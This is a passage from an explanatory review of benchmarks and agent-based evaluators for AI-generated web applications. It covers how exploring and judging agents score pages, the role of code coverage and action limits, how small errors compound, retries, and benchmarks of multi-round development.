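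The agent then gives the intention, static and dynamic scores. Its instructions tie the intention score closely to the page's title and main heading, so a high score is easier to get than readers might expect from its name. The agent can't take screenshots, so it judges the design for the static score from the DOM and the styling code. It can give a high dynamic score only if it has tried all the important interactions and found that they work.

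The falling apple shows why the agent needs both the code and the running page. The agent found the wrong physics by reading the code, and it made the apple disappear by running a loop of ten clicks. The application scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The first two scores were high because an apple suits the subject and this one started above the ground. The application fails because its lowest score is below 0.8. Averaging the scores would give 0.7 and make a gravity simulation with the wrong physics look like a partial success.

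Zhang and colleagues chose 0.8 as the threshold because the agent's instructions reserve scores from 0.8 to 1.0 for applications that satisfy the request well. The threshold has a large effect on the pass rate but hardly changes the order of the models. GPT-5.2 passed 45.5% of the tasks at 0.8, but it would have passed 71.1% at 0.6 and 35.4% at 0.9.

The pass rate also depends on which model runs the agent. On a sample of 200 tasks, 46% of GPT-5.2's applications passed when Gemini 3 Pro was the agent, but 11% passed when GPT-5.2 was the agent. A MiniAppBench pass rate can therefore be compared with the published ones only if the same model ran the agent. *WebViSE* (2026), a paper on training models to design websites, used GPT-5.4 as the agent, so it reports the three scores without a pass rate.

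### Describing a page before reading the request

An agent that knows what it should find may be too quick to find it. If the request was for a picture of a seashell, a few vague curves can look like a seashell. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their agent was too lenient with graphical requests, and they tried a blind procedure on 55 of them:

1. One agent examines the page and its code without seeing the query, and writes a detailed description.
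2. A separate model reads the description and the query, then decides how well they match. It never sees the page and may not assume anything that the description leaves out.

In one example, the user wanted a seashell icon made only of straight lines. The first agent described a seashell made of "simple straight line segments", and the second model gave it full marks.

Zhang and colleagues used both procedures on pages from three models and compared the results with labels that people had checked. The counts in their table add up to 56 good pages and 109 bad ones.

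| | Usual procedure | Blind procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Good pages that passed | 48 of 56 | 34 of 56 |
| Bad pages that failed | 84 of 109 | 105 of 109 |
| Correct verdicts | 80.0% | 84.2% |

(The paper gives 87.27% for the good pages under the usual procedure, which is 48 out of 55, so one of the numbers is probably a slip.)

The blind procedure caught 96% of the bad pages, compared with 77% for the usual one, but it rejected two in five of the good pages. It probably rejected so many because the first agent isn't told which details matter, and a page gets no credit for anything the agent leaves out.

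The blind procedure is better for a developer who wants to publish only good pages, because 89% of the pages it passed were good, compared with 66% for the usual procedure. But it is no better for estimating a pass rate. 56 pages should have passed, while the usual procedure passed 73, which is 17 too many, and the blind one passed 38, which is 18 too few.

### Cookie: explore first and judge afterwards

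Cookie, the evaluator for Cookie-Bench, doesn't use a reference. Yang and colleagues give it the same general instructions for every task, and it works in three stages:

1. **First impression.** A judge model receives a screenshot, the source code, the query and any error messages. It gives provisional scores out of 8 for functionality and aesthetics.
2. **Exploration.** An agent operates the page and reports what happened. Its instructions are to document the page's behaviour and leave the scoring to others.
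3. **Final scoring.** A judge model goes through the video and the list of actions, looks for problems that the screenshot couldn't show, and adjusts the provisional scores.

Yang and colleagues pause the page while the agent thinks. Otherwise, a fast game would keep running after the agent looks at the screen and before it presses a key. The agent also moves the mouse gradually and types at a human speed, because some pages react differently to instant input. Cookie records video and sound throughout, so the judge can notice a jerky animation or a missing sound effect that a few screenshots would not reveal.

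The agent tries to play a card game to the end, but tests only the basic controls of a fast game such as Snake. Its instructions also rule out extreme or unusual inputs. It might therefore never try an empty entry in the to-do list from the previous section, where one disables the "Add" button for good, even though the user asked specifically about empty entries. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues give an empty task as an example of what MiniAppEval's agent should test.

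Yang and colleagues want to delay judgment until all the evidence is in, because an early verdict can affect what a judge notices later. Cookie only partly achieves this, since the final judge starts with the provisional scores and mostly deducts points from them. The judge deducts half a point for a minor problem, one point for a major one and usually at least two for a critical one. It may not deduct points for something just because the agent didn't test it.

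### Did Mario jump?

Yang and colleagues publish the full record of one evaluation. The query was just "Super Mario", and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a platform game with enemies, coins and sound. In the first stage, the judge found all the expected mechanics in the code and gave the game 8.0 for functionality and 7.0 for aesthetics. The agent then played it for 27 steps.

The final judge reported that Mario's jump was too short for the first gap, and that the agent had tried several times to cross it and failed. The judge classed this as a major problem and lowered the functionality score from 8.0 to 7.0. The aesthetics score stayed the same because the first stage had already deducted 0.2 points for the only visual problem, text that overlapped Mario on the title screen.

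A jump that is too short is an example of a fault that only shows up in use. The code for jumping can be correct and the level well drawn, yet the jump can't clear the level's gaps. However, the published list of actions doesn't support the judge's account. The agent pressed the jump key only twice, once to test it and once to avoid an enemy. From step 9 onwards it pressed only the right arrow, and the list ends with Mario at the edge of the gap and the agent planning to jump. The agent also pressed one key at a time, while a person would normally hold the arrow key during the jump. Perhaps the video showed Mario falling into the gap and the judge mistook this for a failed jump.

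The game may still have the fault, and an agent with access to the source code, such as MiniAppEval's, could check for it without playing the game well. Suppose Mario leaves the ground at an upward speed of 12 pixels per frame, and gravity reduces this speed by 0.6 each frame. He spends 2 × 12 / 0.6 = 40 frames in the air. If he runs at 4 pixels per frame, he travels 160 pixels, enough to cross a gap of 150 pixels but not one of 170.

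The one-point deduction, from 8.0 to 7.0, is questionable too. Under Yang and colleagues' rules, an unplayable game should lose three points, so 7.0 is too high if nobody can cross the first gap. If the agent simply never jumped, the game should have kept its 8.0. A score of 7.0 would be right if the gap is possible but frustratingly hard to cross.

### WebCraftBench: using the code to find what is left to try

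An exploring agent can easily spend its time on the same few features. It is also slow, because a language model has to choose each action. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (2026) compared several kinds of automatic testers and found that one based on a language model did not reach high code coverage (the share of a program that runs during testing), partly because it was slow.

Liu and colleagues use coverage to guide the agent in WebCraftBench. The procedure has five steps:

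1. A tool adds a counter to every statement in the application's JavaScript. The counter goes up each time the statement runs.
2. An agent explores the application for up to 100 steps. Its instructions are to discover what the application can do and to test boundary conditions. It can't see the source code or the acceptance criteria, the list of things that the finished application should have or do.
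3. If three actions in a row don't run any new code, a separate model reads the code that has not yet run and suggests what to try next.
4. A program turns the record of the session into a graph, with states of the page as points and the agent's actions as links between them.
5. Judge models score the application from the graph, the screenshots and the rest of the record.

Suppose the agent testing the to-do list has added three tasks and coverage has stopped rising. The lines that deal with an empty entry still haven't run, so the separate model suggests pressing "Add" with nothing in the field. The agent does so and sees the message, but it will find the fault only if it then tries to add another task.

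The graph keeps the judges from reading nearly identical pages repeatedly. Before comparing two records of a page, the program removes scripts, styling and details that keep changing, such as the time on a clock. If the remaining content is identical, the two records count as one state. The to-do list might have one state when it is empty, another when it contains a task and a third when it shows the message. This comparison probably works less well for a game on a canvas, where the DOM may stay the same for the whole game, but the judges also have screenshots.

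The judging has three parts, including visual aesthetics and usability. The judges look at up to five screenshots for aesthetics and use the whole record of the session for usability. In both parts, one model lists strengths, another lists defects, and a final judge checks their claims against the evidence. The final judge scores the application five times on a scale from 0 to 5. The highest and lowest scores don't count, and the average of the other three is multiplied by 20. For example, scores of 3.2, 3.5, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.4 give an average of 3.63 and a result of 72.7.

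For the third part, requirement alignment, a judging agent searches the record and decides whether the application meets each acceptance criterion. It has to cite something that happened in the running application, because code that never ran doesn't count as evidence.

Exploration and scoring are separate stages, but Claude Opus 4.8 did both in the main experiment. Separating them may not help if that model misunderstands a certain kind of page.

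### What coverage can settle

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the suggestions on 360 applications written by Claude Opus 5. They measured function coverage, the share of an application's functions that ran at least once.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Median function coverage | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Applications at 100% | 38 | 52 |
| Applications below 90% | 139 | 99 |
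| Applications below 70% | 17 | 15 |

The improvement is modest because the agent already ran most of the code without help. The suggestions mainly helped with applications where the agent ran between 70% and 90% of the code. When it ran less than 70%, the usual cause was a fault that blocked it, such as a first page that immediately showed an error. Suggestions can't get an agent past such a fault, which would also stop a user. Liu and colleagues expect guidance to matter more as models build more complex applications, which is plausible, though this experiment doesn't test it.

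Coverage is good evidence of which code ran during a test. If the code for a "Save" button never ran, the test didn't check whether saving works. Coverage also lets a reader judge how thoroughly the agent explored, which neither MiniAppEval nor Cookie measures.

However, code can run and still be wrong. In the apple simulation, the line with the wrong physics runs in every frame, so it counts as covered from the start. A function can also count as covered when parts of it haven't run. If one function handles both normal and empty entries in the to-do list, adding "Buy milk" is enough to cover it. The counters that trigger the suggestions are more precise, since they track individual statements.

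Coverage also doesn't detect missing code. The to-do list breaks because it lacks a line that enables the button again, and coverage measures only the code that exists. The agent could reach 100% coverage by adding a task and trying an empty entry, without discovering the fault. Leaving out half of the requested features may even make high coverage easier to reach, because there is less code to run. WebCraftBench relies on its acceptance criteria to catch such omissions.

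### Who sees what

The three evaluators give different information to the agent that explores.

| | MiniAppEval | Cookie | WebCraftBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the checklist? | The exploring agent | Nobody, as tasks have no checklist | The judge of requirement alignment |
| Who sees the source code? | The exploring agent | The judge, before exploration | The model that makes suggestions |
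| Does the explorer also score? | Yes | No | No |
| Should it try unusual inputs? | Yes | No | Yes |

The exploring agent receives the reference for every task, including those whose references the maintainers of MiniAppBench don't publish. For Cookie, the table follows the agent's published instructions, which have no place for the source code, although the paper's description of the Super Mario test lists it among the things the agent receives.

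A checklist can point the agent to things it would otherwise miss, such as the end of the seven-day week, but it may also make the agent pay less attention to everything else. WebCraftBench avoids this by hiding the criteria from the explorer, but the explorer may then never take the actions needed to check a criterion. The suggestions only partly solve this problem because they are based on the code, not on what the user asked for.

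Access to the code has a similar trade-off. It lets an agent find mistakes that are hard to see, like the apple's constant speed. But an agent that has read the code for a feature may too readily judge that the feature works, and it may find a hidden control that no user would notice. An agent that sees only the page is closer to the user's position.

Separating exploration from scoring lets several judges score the same record, as Liu and colleagues did to check whether their results depended on the judge. But the judge can't go back and try something again. In the Super Mario test, Cookie's judge had only the record, while a single agent that explored and scored could have made one more jump to settle the doubt about the gap.

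### The application's fault or the agent's?

Free exploration has the same main weakness as test cases in plain language: when a check fails, the fault may be the application's or the agent's. An agent can also miss a fault that is there. According to *GUITestScape* (2026), a benchmark for agents that test software, finding a fault takes three stages, and the agent can fail at each of them. For the to-do list, they would be:

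1. **Reaching** the right situation, with the list open and the text field empty.
2. **Triggering** the fault by pressing "Add" and then trying to add "Buy milk".
3. **Recognising** that a button which no longer responds is a fault and not a deliberate feature.

In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents find faults, using 95 that they planted in 20 web applications. Half of the applications were real open-source projects, and half were imitations of commercial products such as Gmail. To make the faults realistic, they based them on patterns from 3,595 bug fixes in real software. They replayed the same actions on a clean copy and a faulty copy of each application, and kept a fault only if it was visible in the faulty copy.

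The agents received a running application and a limited number of actions, with no list of what to test. The best of the seven agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, found 72.6% of the faults, and the worst found 6.3%. The best agent reached nearly all the places where the faults were, so it missed most of the remaining faults because it didn't perform the right action or didn't realise that the result was wrong. Allowing more actions helped agents explore more of an application but didn't solve this problem. This is strong evidence that high coverage alone doesn't make a test reliable.

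These figures don't transfer directly to the three evaluators, because the agents in GUITAR-Bench saw only screenshots and had no user request to compare the application with. Its applications may well be more complicated than a typical generated page, too. Still, Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks which use agents as judges generally don't measure how good those agents are at testing. All three teams report agreement with people's verdicts, which is useful evidence but doesn't show how many faults an agent missed.

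The effect of a missed feature depends on the scoring rules. Suppose an application has a working "Export" button that the agent never presses. WebCraftBench would fail a criterion about exporting, because nobody saw the button work. In Cookie, the button would keep the credit it got when the judge read the code. If the button were broken in a way the code didn't reveal, WebCraftBench would still fail it, this time correctly, while Cookie would give it undeserved credit. MiniAppEval is closer to WebCraftBench, since it reserves high dynamic scores for applications whose key interactions the agent has tried.

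Incomplete exploration therefore tends to make scores too low in WebCraftBench and too high in Cookie. It may also affect some models more than others, because an agent can easily notice that a page crashes when it opens but is more likely to miss the subtler mistakes that strong models probably make.

Checking some of the failures by hand can show how often the agent caused them. For the Super Mario game, a person could do this in less than a minute by holding down the right arrow, pressing the space bar at the edge of the gap, and seeing whether Mario lands on the other side.

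## Counting evaluation steps: what the number means and how many are enough

Cookie's agent tested the Super Mario game for 27 steps without establishing whether Mario could cross the first gap. Other evaluators stop after 15 steps or go on to 100. These numbers are hard to compare because papers on web benchmarks use "step" to mean at least four different things.

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
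| Protocol step: a stage of the evaluation procedure | WebCraftBench has four: adding counters to the code, exploring, building the graph and scoring |
| Evaluator action: a click, keystroke or similar act | InteractGUI Bench averages 8.87 steps per task, though some are checks and not actions |
| Action limit: the most actions an evaluator may take | 15 per test in WebUIProof, 100 per application in WebCraftBench |
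| Development round: a request to change the same artifact | 20 per project in Web-Bench |

Web-Bench's 20 rounds are work for the model that writes the application. The other numbers describe how somebody tests the result.

*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced InteractGUI Bench, in which models rebuild 984 Linux desktop applications from screenshots and written instructions. Each task has a test script of 1 to 28 steps, with an average of 8.87. A step can be an action (a click, some typing or a menu choice) or a check that a button is present, a colour is right or the layout resembles the screenshot. The average number of actions is therefore lower than 8.87.

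### What the step column counts

Zhang and colleagues grade complexity in their comparison table by the number of protocol steps (one is low, two to five is mid, and more than five is high). Several of the grades are hard to reproduce.

| Suite | Grade | What happens in the test |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | High | A program runs about eight tests on a function in one go |
| MBPP | High | A program runs three tests in one go |
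| ArtifactsBench | Mid | A script takes three screenshots and a judge scores ten checklist items |
| MiniAppBench | High | An agent explores the page and scores it |
| WebDev Arena | None | A person tries two applications for as long as they like |

HumanEval and MBPP should both rate low for number of evaluation steps if each run of the tests counts as one step. If each test counts as a step, HumanEval rates high but MBPP only mid, so neither method rates both high. ArtifactsBench rates mid if the steps are screenshots and high if they are checklist items.

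MiniAppBench's own grade is puzzling too. Zhang and colleagues describe four stages (generating the code, assembling it, collecting evidence and scoring), which would make the grade mid. It is probably high because the agent's actions were counted as steps. But if actions count, the arena should have a grade as well, since a voter can easily click more than five times.

FullFront's grade is also high. Zhang and colleagues group it with suites that use fixed click scripts, which might explain the grade, but Liu and colleagues list it as a suite that doesn't interact with the page.

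Even a consistent count would measure the test procedure, not the difficulty of the task. WebCraftBench, for example, puts its shortest and longest requests through the same four stages. A program that finds the factors of a huge number is hard to write, but a single multiplication can check its answer. A form with thirty text fields is easy to write, but filling it in by hand takes at least thirty actions.

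### Actions come in different sizes

Counting evaluator actions is more informative, but what one evaluator does in a single action may take another several. MiniAppEval's agent can fill in a whole form with one command. It can also run a short program that clicks on an apple ten times, which would appear in its log as one step because each logged step is one response from the model.

In WebUIProof, typing into a field also presses Enter. Waiting five seconds and giving the verdict each count as an action, so a limit of five actions leaves at most four for the test itself.

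The unit a limit applies to matters even more. WebUIProof's limit of 15 actions is less strict than WebCraftBench's 100 because it applies to each test, not to the whole application. WebUIProof has about 3,000 tests for 219 pages, or roughly 14 per page, so its agent can take about 200 actions on a typical page. WebCraftBench's 100 actions come to about seven for each of the 13.8 acceptance criteria in an average checklist. The longest checklist has 77 criteria, which leaves 1.3 actions for each. That is tight but may be enough, since one action can provide evidence for several criteria and some need only a look at the page.

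MiniAppBench caps each run at 15 minutes. Under a time limit, a slow model may get fewer actions than a fast one.

### Does a higher limit help?

Tsai and colleagues tested this for WebUIProof. People judged whether each of 100 samples showed full, partial or no success, and the team compared these verdicts with the agent's under three action limits.

| Result | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | Limit of 15 |
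|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people | 80.0% | 84.0% | 86.7% |
| Ran out of actions | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Action didn't work as expected | 10.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Couldn't find an element | 3.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

(The column for a limit of 10 adds up to 100.7%, so one of its figures must be slightly off.)

The higher limits helped, mainly because the agent stopped running out of actions. However, failures to find an element nearly tripled, and at a limit of 15 they account for about two thirds of the remaining disagreements. Some of these failures may come from tests that used to stop at the limit and now continue long enough for the agent to get lost. Raising the limit to 20 would probably not reduce them much, because no test was still running out of actions.

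The improvement from 10 to 15 is less than three points, which could be due to chance with so few samples. In a separate comparison with the usual limit of 15, Tsai and colleagues found agreement of 82%, 85% and 86% for pages from three models, all a little below the 86.7% in this experiment.

Larger applications need more actions. In GUITAR-Bench, Wang and colleagues gave agents up to 500 actions to find planted faults. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, had found 37.9% of the faults after 100 actions, 72.6% after 300 and 75.8% after 500. With a limit of 100, it would have missed almost half of the faults it found in 300. The same model in a simpler harness was slower, finding 42.1% after 300 actions and 52.6% after 500.

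A step limit can also distort results for other kinds of long tasks. *Odysseys* (2026) tests agents on web errands such as planning a trip. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the hard tasks perfectly with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with 200. But in one run it used 140 steps to compare hotel prices and never wrote the trip plan.

Extra actions are also wasted if the agent never tries the right sequence. In one of GUITAR-Bench's faults, a "Create" button turns grey when someone types in the search box. None of the six models in the simpler harness found any fault of this type, usually because they never tried the button at the right moment. In another case, an agent saw an error but missed it. It entered 421 into a Roman numeral converter, got CDXX (420), and noted that the converter was working normally.

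### How small errors add up

Each action is also another chance for the evaluator to make a mistake. Suppose it performs each action correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks, gives the probability of completing t actions without a mistake as pᵗ. An evaluator that gets 98% of its actions right would therefore complete a 20-action check without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

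| Actions in the check | 98% correct per action | 99.5% correct per action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% |

Suppose a benchmark tests 100 working online shops, buying something takes 20 actions, and the evaluator has a 2% chance of getting each action wrong. If any mistake fails the test, about 33 of the shops will fail. The error can also favour some models over others. A model that spreads its checkout over three pages gives the evaluator more actions to perform, and so more chances to make a mistake, than one that puts everything on a single page.

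This problem comes from checks that need many actions, not from a high limit by itself. A check that needs four actions is no riskier with a limit of 15 than with a limit of five, so it makes sense to combine a generous limit with short checks. Five separate checks of four actions would each have a 92% chance of running without a mistake, and a mistake in one wouldn't affect the others.

But short checks miss faults that depend on what happened earlier, like the one in the to-do list.

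The formula is only a rough guide, because a real model's accuracy isn't constant and it sometimes notices and corrects its own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. It suggests that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

The results from InteractGUI Bench also suggest that failures come in clusters, although these are mostly the applications' failures, not the evaluator's. GPT-5.2's applications passed 72.5% of the click steps, and a task counts as solved only if every step passes. If all kinds of step passed that often and independently, a nine-step script would succeed about 6% of the time, but GPT-5.2 solved 27% of the tasks. Short scripts explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that 14.5% of its applications didn't start and so failed every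 step.

### Retries, state checks and coverage

The simplest remedy is to repeat a failed test. *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on two collections of web tests with known correct verdicts. An agent limited to 15 actions wrongly marked 114 of 502 cases as failed in one collection, and with a limit of 20 it wrongly marked 132 of 429 as failed in the other. In both collections, that was about four in ten of the cases that should have passed.

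If the agent's mistakes were independent, running these tests again should correct about six in ten. A plain rerun corrected only 17.5% in the first collection and 32.6% in the second, because the agent tended to repeat its mistakes. In one example, it had to upvote a post in a particular section of a forum, and it got stuck on the home page both times.

In Hong and colleagues' own method, a model reads the record of the failed attempt, chooses a point to restart from and suggests what to do differently. The agent might reach the goal by another route, scroll or open a menu to reveal hidden controls, or repeat an action to see whether it fails every time. One round corrected 45.6% and 47.0% of the cases wrongly marked as failures.

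Retries can also cause broken features to pass, since one apparent success is enough to overturn a failure. In the first collection, one round of retries corrected 52 wrong failures but also turned 20 correct failures into passes. Overall accuracy still rose from 69.9% to 76.1%. But repeating only the failed tests can never lower a pass rate, so scores with and without retries aren't comparable.

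State checks can catch a mistake before it affects later actions. After typing "Buy milk", the evaluator can confirm that the words are in the text field before it presses "Add". If an evaluator that was 98% accurate per action caught and repaired three quarters of its mistakes this way, its accuracy would rise to 99.5%, and its chance of finishing a 20-action check without an uncorrected mistake would rise from 67% to 90%. The evaluator should still record every repeated action, because a button that works only on the second press is a fault in the application.

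*Specializing LLM Agents for Natural Language GUI Test Execution* (2026) uses a stricter state check to measure the abilities of testing agents. It compares each navigation step with a trusted run and, after an error, restores the correct context before continuing. A benchmark for generated applications can't easily do this, because each model builds a different page and no trusted run exists. It can still make simpler checks. For example, MiniAppEval requires its agent to confirm from changes in the DOM that its interactions worked.

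WebCraftBench's agent has a limit of 100 actions but may finish sooner. Coverage is a better guide to whether it has done enough than the number of actions, since an agent could use all 100 pressing the same button. But higher coverage doesn't make each action more reliable or help an agent recognise a fault. In GUITAR-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash saw 74.0% of the interface elements and DeepSeek-V4-Pro saw 65.1%, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro found slightly more of the faults.

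### What to report

No single number of steps is enough for every application. A limit is probably high enough if very few tests reach it and raising it hardly changes the verdicts. To let readers judge this, a benchmark's authors should publish:

- what counts as one action, including whether waiting and giving a verdict count
- the limit, and whether it applies to each test or to the whole application
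- the median and range of actions used, separately for each model's applications
- the share of tests that reached the limit, and how the evaluator scored them
- the number of retries, and whether one success was enough to pass
- the share of failed tests in which people found that the application worked

Most of this would fit in a few lines. A report on an imagined suite might read: "Each test allowed up to 15 actions, including waits and the verdict. Tests used a median of 6 actions, with a range of 2 to 15. We counted the 3% of tests that reached the limit as failures. We did not retry any tests. People checked 100 failed tests and found that the application worked in 12."

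## Testing development over many rounds and whole applications

Suppose the teacher gets a working multiplication quiz and later asks for a timer. The model adds the timer, but the star for ten correct answers no longer appears. A benchmark that sends one request and scores one artifact can't detect this, because there was no earlier feature to break. It also can't show whether a model asks for clarification when a request is unclear or makes good use of a complaint. And because many single-request suites require a page that runs without a server, a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can handle user accounts, stored data or payments.

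### Twenty tasks in a row

Each Web-Bench project has 20 linked tasks, and Xu and colleagues run test scripts on the application after each one. If a test fails, the model gets the error message and one more try. A second failure ends the project, and the remaining tasks count as failed.

The main score, pass@1, stops counting at the first failure of any kind, while pass@2 stops only when a second attempt fails. A model that slips at task 6, repairs it and finally gets stuck at task 16 has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@2 of 75%. (HumanEval's pass@2 is different, because its attempts are independent and the model never sees an error message.)

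The stopping rule gives a fairly good model a low score. If every task were equally hard and a model passed each one with probability p, its expected pass@1 would be (p + p² + … + p²⁰) / 20.

| Chance of passing each task | Expected pass@1 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, had the highest pass@1 in the original paper, at 25.1%. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 14.2% at the first attempt and 21.7% after the retry. The score after the retry rose to 29.8% when the model also received a summary of what had happened inside the application. By the formula, a model that passed about 74% of the tasks it reached would score 14.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed only 0.6% of the 487 tasks in the hardest group at the first attempt, but this figure doesn't separate the tasks it failed from those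 it never reached.

The original comparison also let Anthropic's models read up to 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time but all other models only 10,000, and it cut off whatever didn't fit. The finished projects average about 1,950 lines of code, which is probably more than 10,000 tokens. Many models may therefore have worked on the later tasks without seeing all of their own code, which may explain some of Claude's lead.

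Nine of the Web-Bench projects are online shops that use server or database frameworks, so the benchmark covers some back-end work. But its tasks read like instructions to a developer, with details the teacher would never include. One task specifies the component to create, the file to put it in, the CSS class to use and a width of 300 pixels.

### Losing earlier features

*FronTalk* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) takes every model through all ten rounds of a conversation, then checks how much of the earlier work has survived. Its 100 conversations cover topics from real websites. GPT-4o wrote the user's goal for each round and the test cases for it, and people edited 73% of the tests. During a run, another language model plays the user and turns each goal into a request that fits the current page, either in text or by drawing on a screenshot. An evaluator agent checks the finished page.

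The forgetting rate compares two counts of passed tests for the first nine rounds. If a model passed 30 of these tests right after building the features, but the final page passes only 24, the forgetting rate is 1 − 24/30, or 20%. This is a net figure, so a later round that repairs an old fault cancels out a loss.

Wu and colleagues also gave each model all ten wishes in a single request, which makes it possible to measure the effect of spreading them over several rounds.

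| Model | Pass rate, single request | Pass rate, ten rounds | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.5% | 45.5% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 24.7% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% | 75.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.4% | 56.0% | 21.4% |

Claude was the best of the 20 models with a single request, but Gemini was the best over ten rounds. Someone who develops in rounds would therefore have chosen the wrong model from a single-request benchmark. Forgetting explains only part of Claude's drop, since undoing it would raise the pass rate only to just under 60%. Wu and colleagues found that Claude also gets worse as the conversation gets longer.

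A model that passes few tests has little to forget, so a low forgetting rate doesn't by itself show that it did well. GLM-4.1V-Thinking had a forgetting rate of only 5.8%, but it passed just 18.2% of the tests.

Most of the models that can read images did worse with drawings than with text. The most common error was copying the look of a sketch without its function, for example by adding navigation arrows that did nothing.

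Forgetting also depends on the harness. GPT-4o's forgetting rate fell from 21.4% to 0.4%, and its pass rate rose to 65.3%, when an agent rechecked the page against every request so far and the model then rewrote its code. Repeating the old requests alone reduced the forgetting rate to 6.3%. A team whose tools rerun old tests after every change therefore has less reason to worry about forgetting.

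### Asking before building

For *InteractWeb-Bench*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of the 101 WebGen-Bench specifications for four kinds of simulated user, which gave 404 tasks. The examples in this table are invented.

| User | What happens to the specification | How the teacher might sound |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Most details disappear | "Make a times-table quiz." |
| Rambling | Chatter surrounds the details | The request comes halfway through a story about a school trip |
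| Intuitive | Moods replace technical terms | "It should feel like a sunny morning." |
| Contradictory | Some of the wishes conflict | "Put everything on one page, and give each table its own page." |

At each turn, the model can clarify by asking the user a question, implement by writing code, verify by having the page inspected in a browser, or submit the result. It has 15 to 25 turns, depending on the task's difficulty. When the model asks a question, the simulated user looks up the answer in the original specification and reveals only what the model asked about. The contradictory user first defends the impossible wish, then gives in.

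The best of nine models, Qwen3.6-Plus, met 38.8% of the requirements, weighted by difficulty. It asked 0.01 questions per task, or about four across all 404 tasks. GPT-4.1-mini asked the most, 0.94 per task, but came seventh with 29.4%. Asking helps only if the question is good and the model can build what the user describes. Fewer than 40% of each model's questions uncovered a hidden requirement. These results are from April 2026 and don't include the newest models.

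All nine models did best with the rambling user and worst with the minimal one. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, scored 53.7% with the rambling user and 26.5% with the minimal one. This is partly a result of the design, because the rambling request still contains everything the model needs, while the minimal request leaves out details such as colours, and no model can guess that somebody wants a cornsilk background. A low score with the minimal user is good evidence that the model didn't ask about missing details, but weaker evidence that the website is bad, because real people who don't mention a colour often don't mind which one they get.

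Wu and colleagues found a similar drop in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o. Its pass rate fell from 56.0% to 23.9% when the user only answered questions, and to 16.4% when the user mostly chose between options the model offered. The number of turns stayed the same, so each turn spent on a question left one fewer for building.

### Learning from complaints

Asuka-Bench, by Wang and colleagues, also starts with a vague request, but its simulated user reports problems without being asked. The model being tested builds a first version, and an evaluator agent checks it against a detailed specification that the model never sees. A language model turns the failed checks into feedback, which the model being tested uses to revise its work. The usual limit is three rounds, including the first version.

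The 784 checks depend on one another. In an online shop, for example, the check that the price changes with the chosen size might depend on a check of the product page. If the product page check fails, the evaluator skips the price check, which gets no points and produces no feedback.

The table shows the share of checks passed, weighted by difficulty, for three models in the same harness.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Projects with no failures |
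|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.6% | 82.1% | 90.1% | 52% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 44.3% | 74.7% | 86.6% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 40.2% | 61.1% | 72.9% | 24% |

Kimi started 4 points ahead of Qwen and finished almost 14 ahead, an increase that testing only the first version would have missed. The last column is much lower than the one before it because a project has about 16 checks and fails if any one of them fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 50 projects when given eight rounds, so every task is possible and the limit of three rounds strongly affects the results.

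Wang and colleagues also tested models with the full specification and only one round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.1% that way and 89.4% when it started from the vague request and had three rounds. The feedback between rounds came from the same checks that determine the score, so the model in effect learned which tests it had failed. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that people should write vague requests.

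Skipping checks can lower a score unfairly. When any fault in an earlier check blocked all the checks that depended on it, scores averaged 6.0 points lower than when every check was run on the same artifacts. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the dependent checks if at least half of the earlier check's expected outcomes were right, which reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

The effect on feedback may be larger. In a separate comparison, three of four models finished with higher scores when the evaluator ran every check and reported every failure. Seed-2.0-Pro, for instance, reached 69.6% instead of 51.8%. Models fixed a larger share of the reported faults when the reports covered only basic faults, but those reports listed fewer faults.

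### Adding features to the model's own application

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model can extend an application it built itself. Each of the 32 projects starts with a WebGen-Bench specification, followed by nine requests for new features. A language model adapted these features from real products with a similar purpose. In one request, the owner of a page of links wants to pin favourites to the top, and adds that unpinning a link "should drop it back where it used to sit".

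Each follow-up request has five tests. Three cover the new feature, one combines it with an earlier feature, and one repeats a test from an earlier round. The model never receives the test results.

Fable 5 and Kimi K3 had the best overall scores of 14 models, but their scores of 0.694 and 0.684 out of 1 are too close to rank. GPT 5.6 Sol was third with 0.622. Fable 5 also wrote the follow-up requests. Nukrai and colleagues repeated the scoring with judge models from other companies and found no sign that judges favoured models from their own family, but this doesn't rule out that Fable 5 had an advantage from writing the requests.

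Forgetting was a smaller problem than in FronTalk. Tests that had passed earlier passed again in 94.8% of cases. The models are newer than FronTalk's, and their harness lets them run and inspect the application as they work. Tests that combined features were the hardest. Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models, often kept a separate copy of the data on each page, so an item added on one page did not appear on the others.

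### What one early mistake costs

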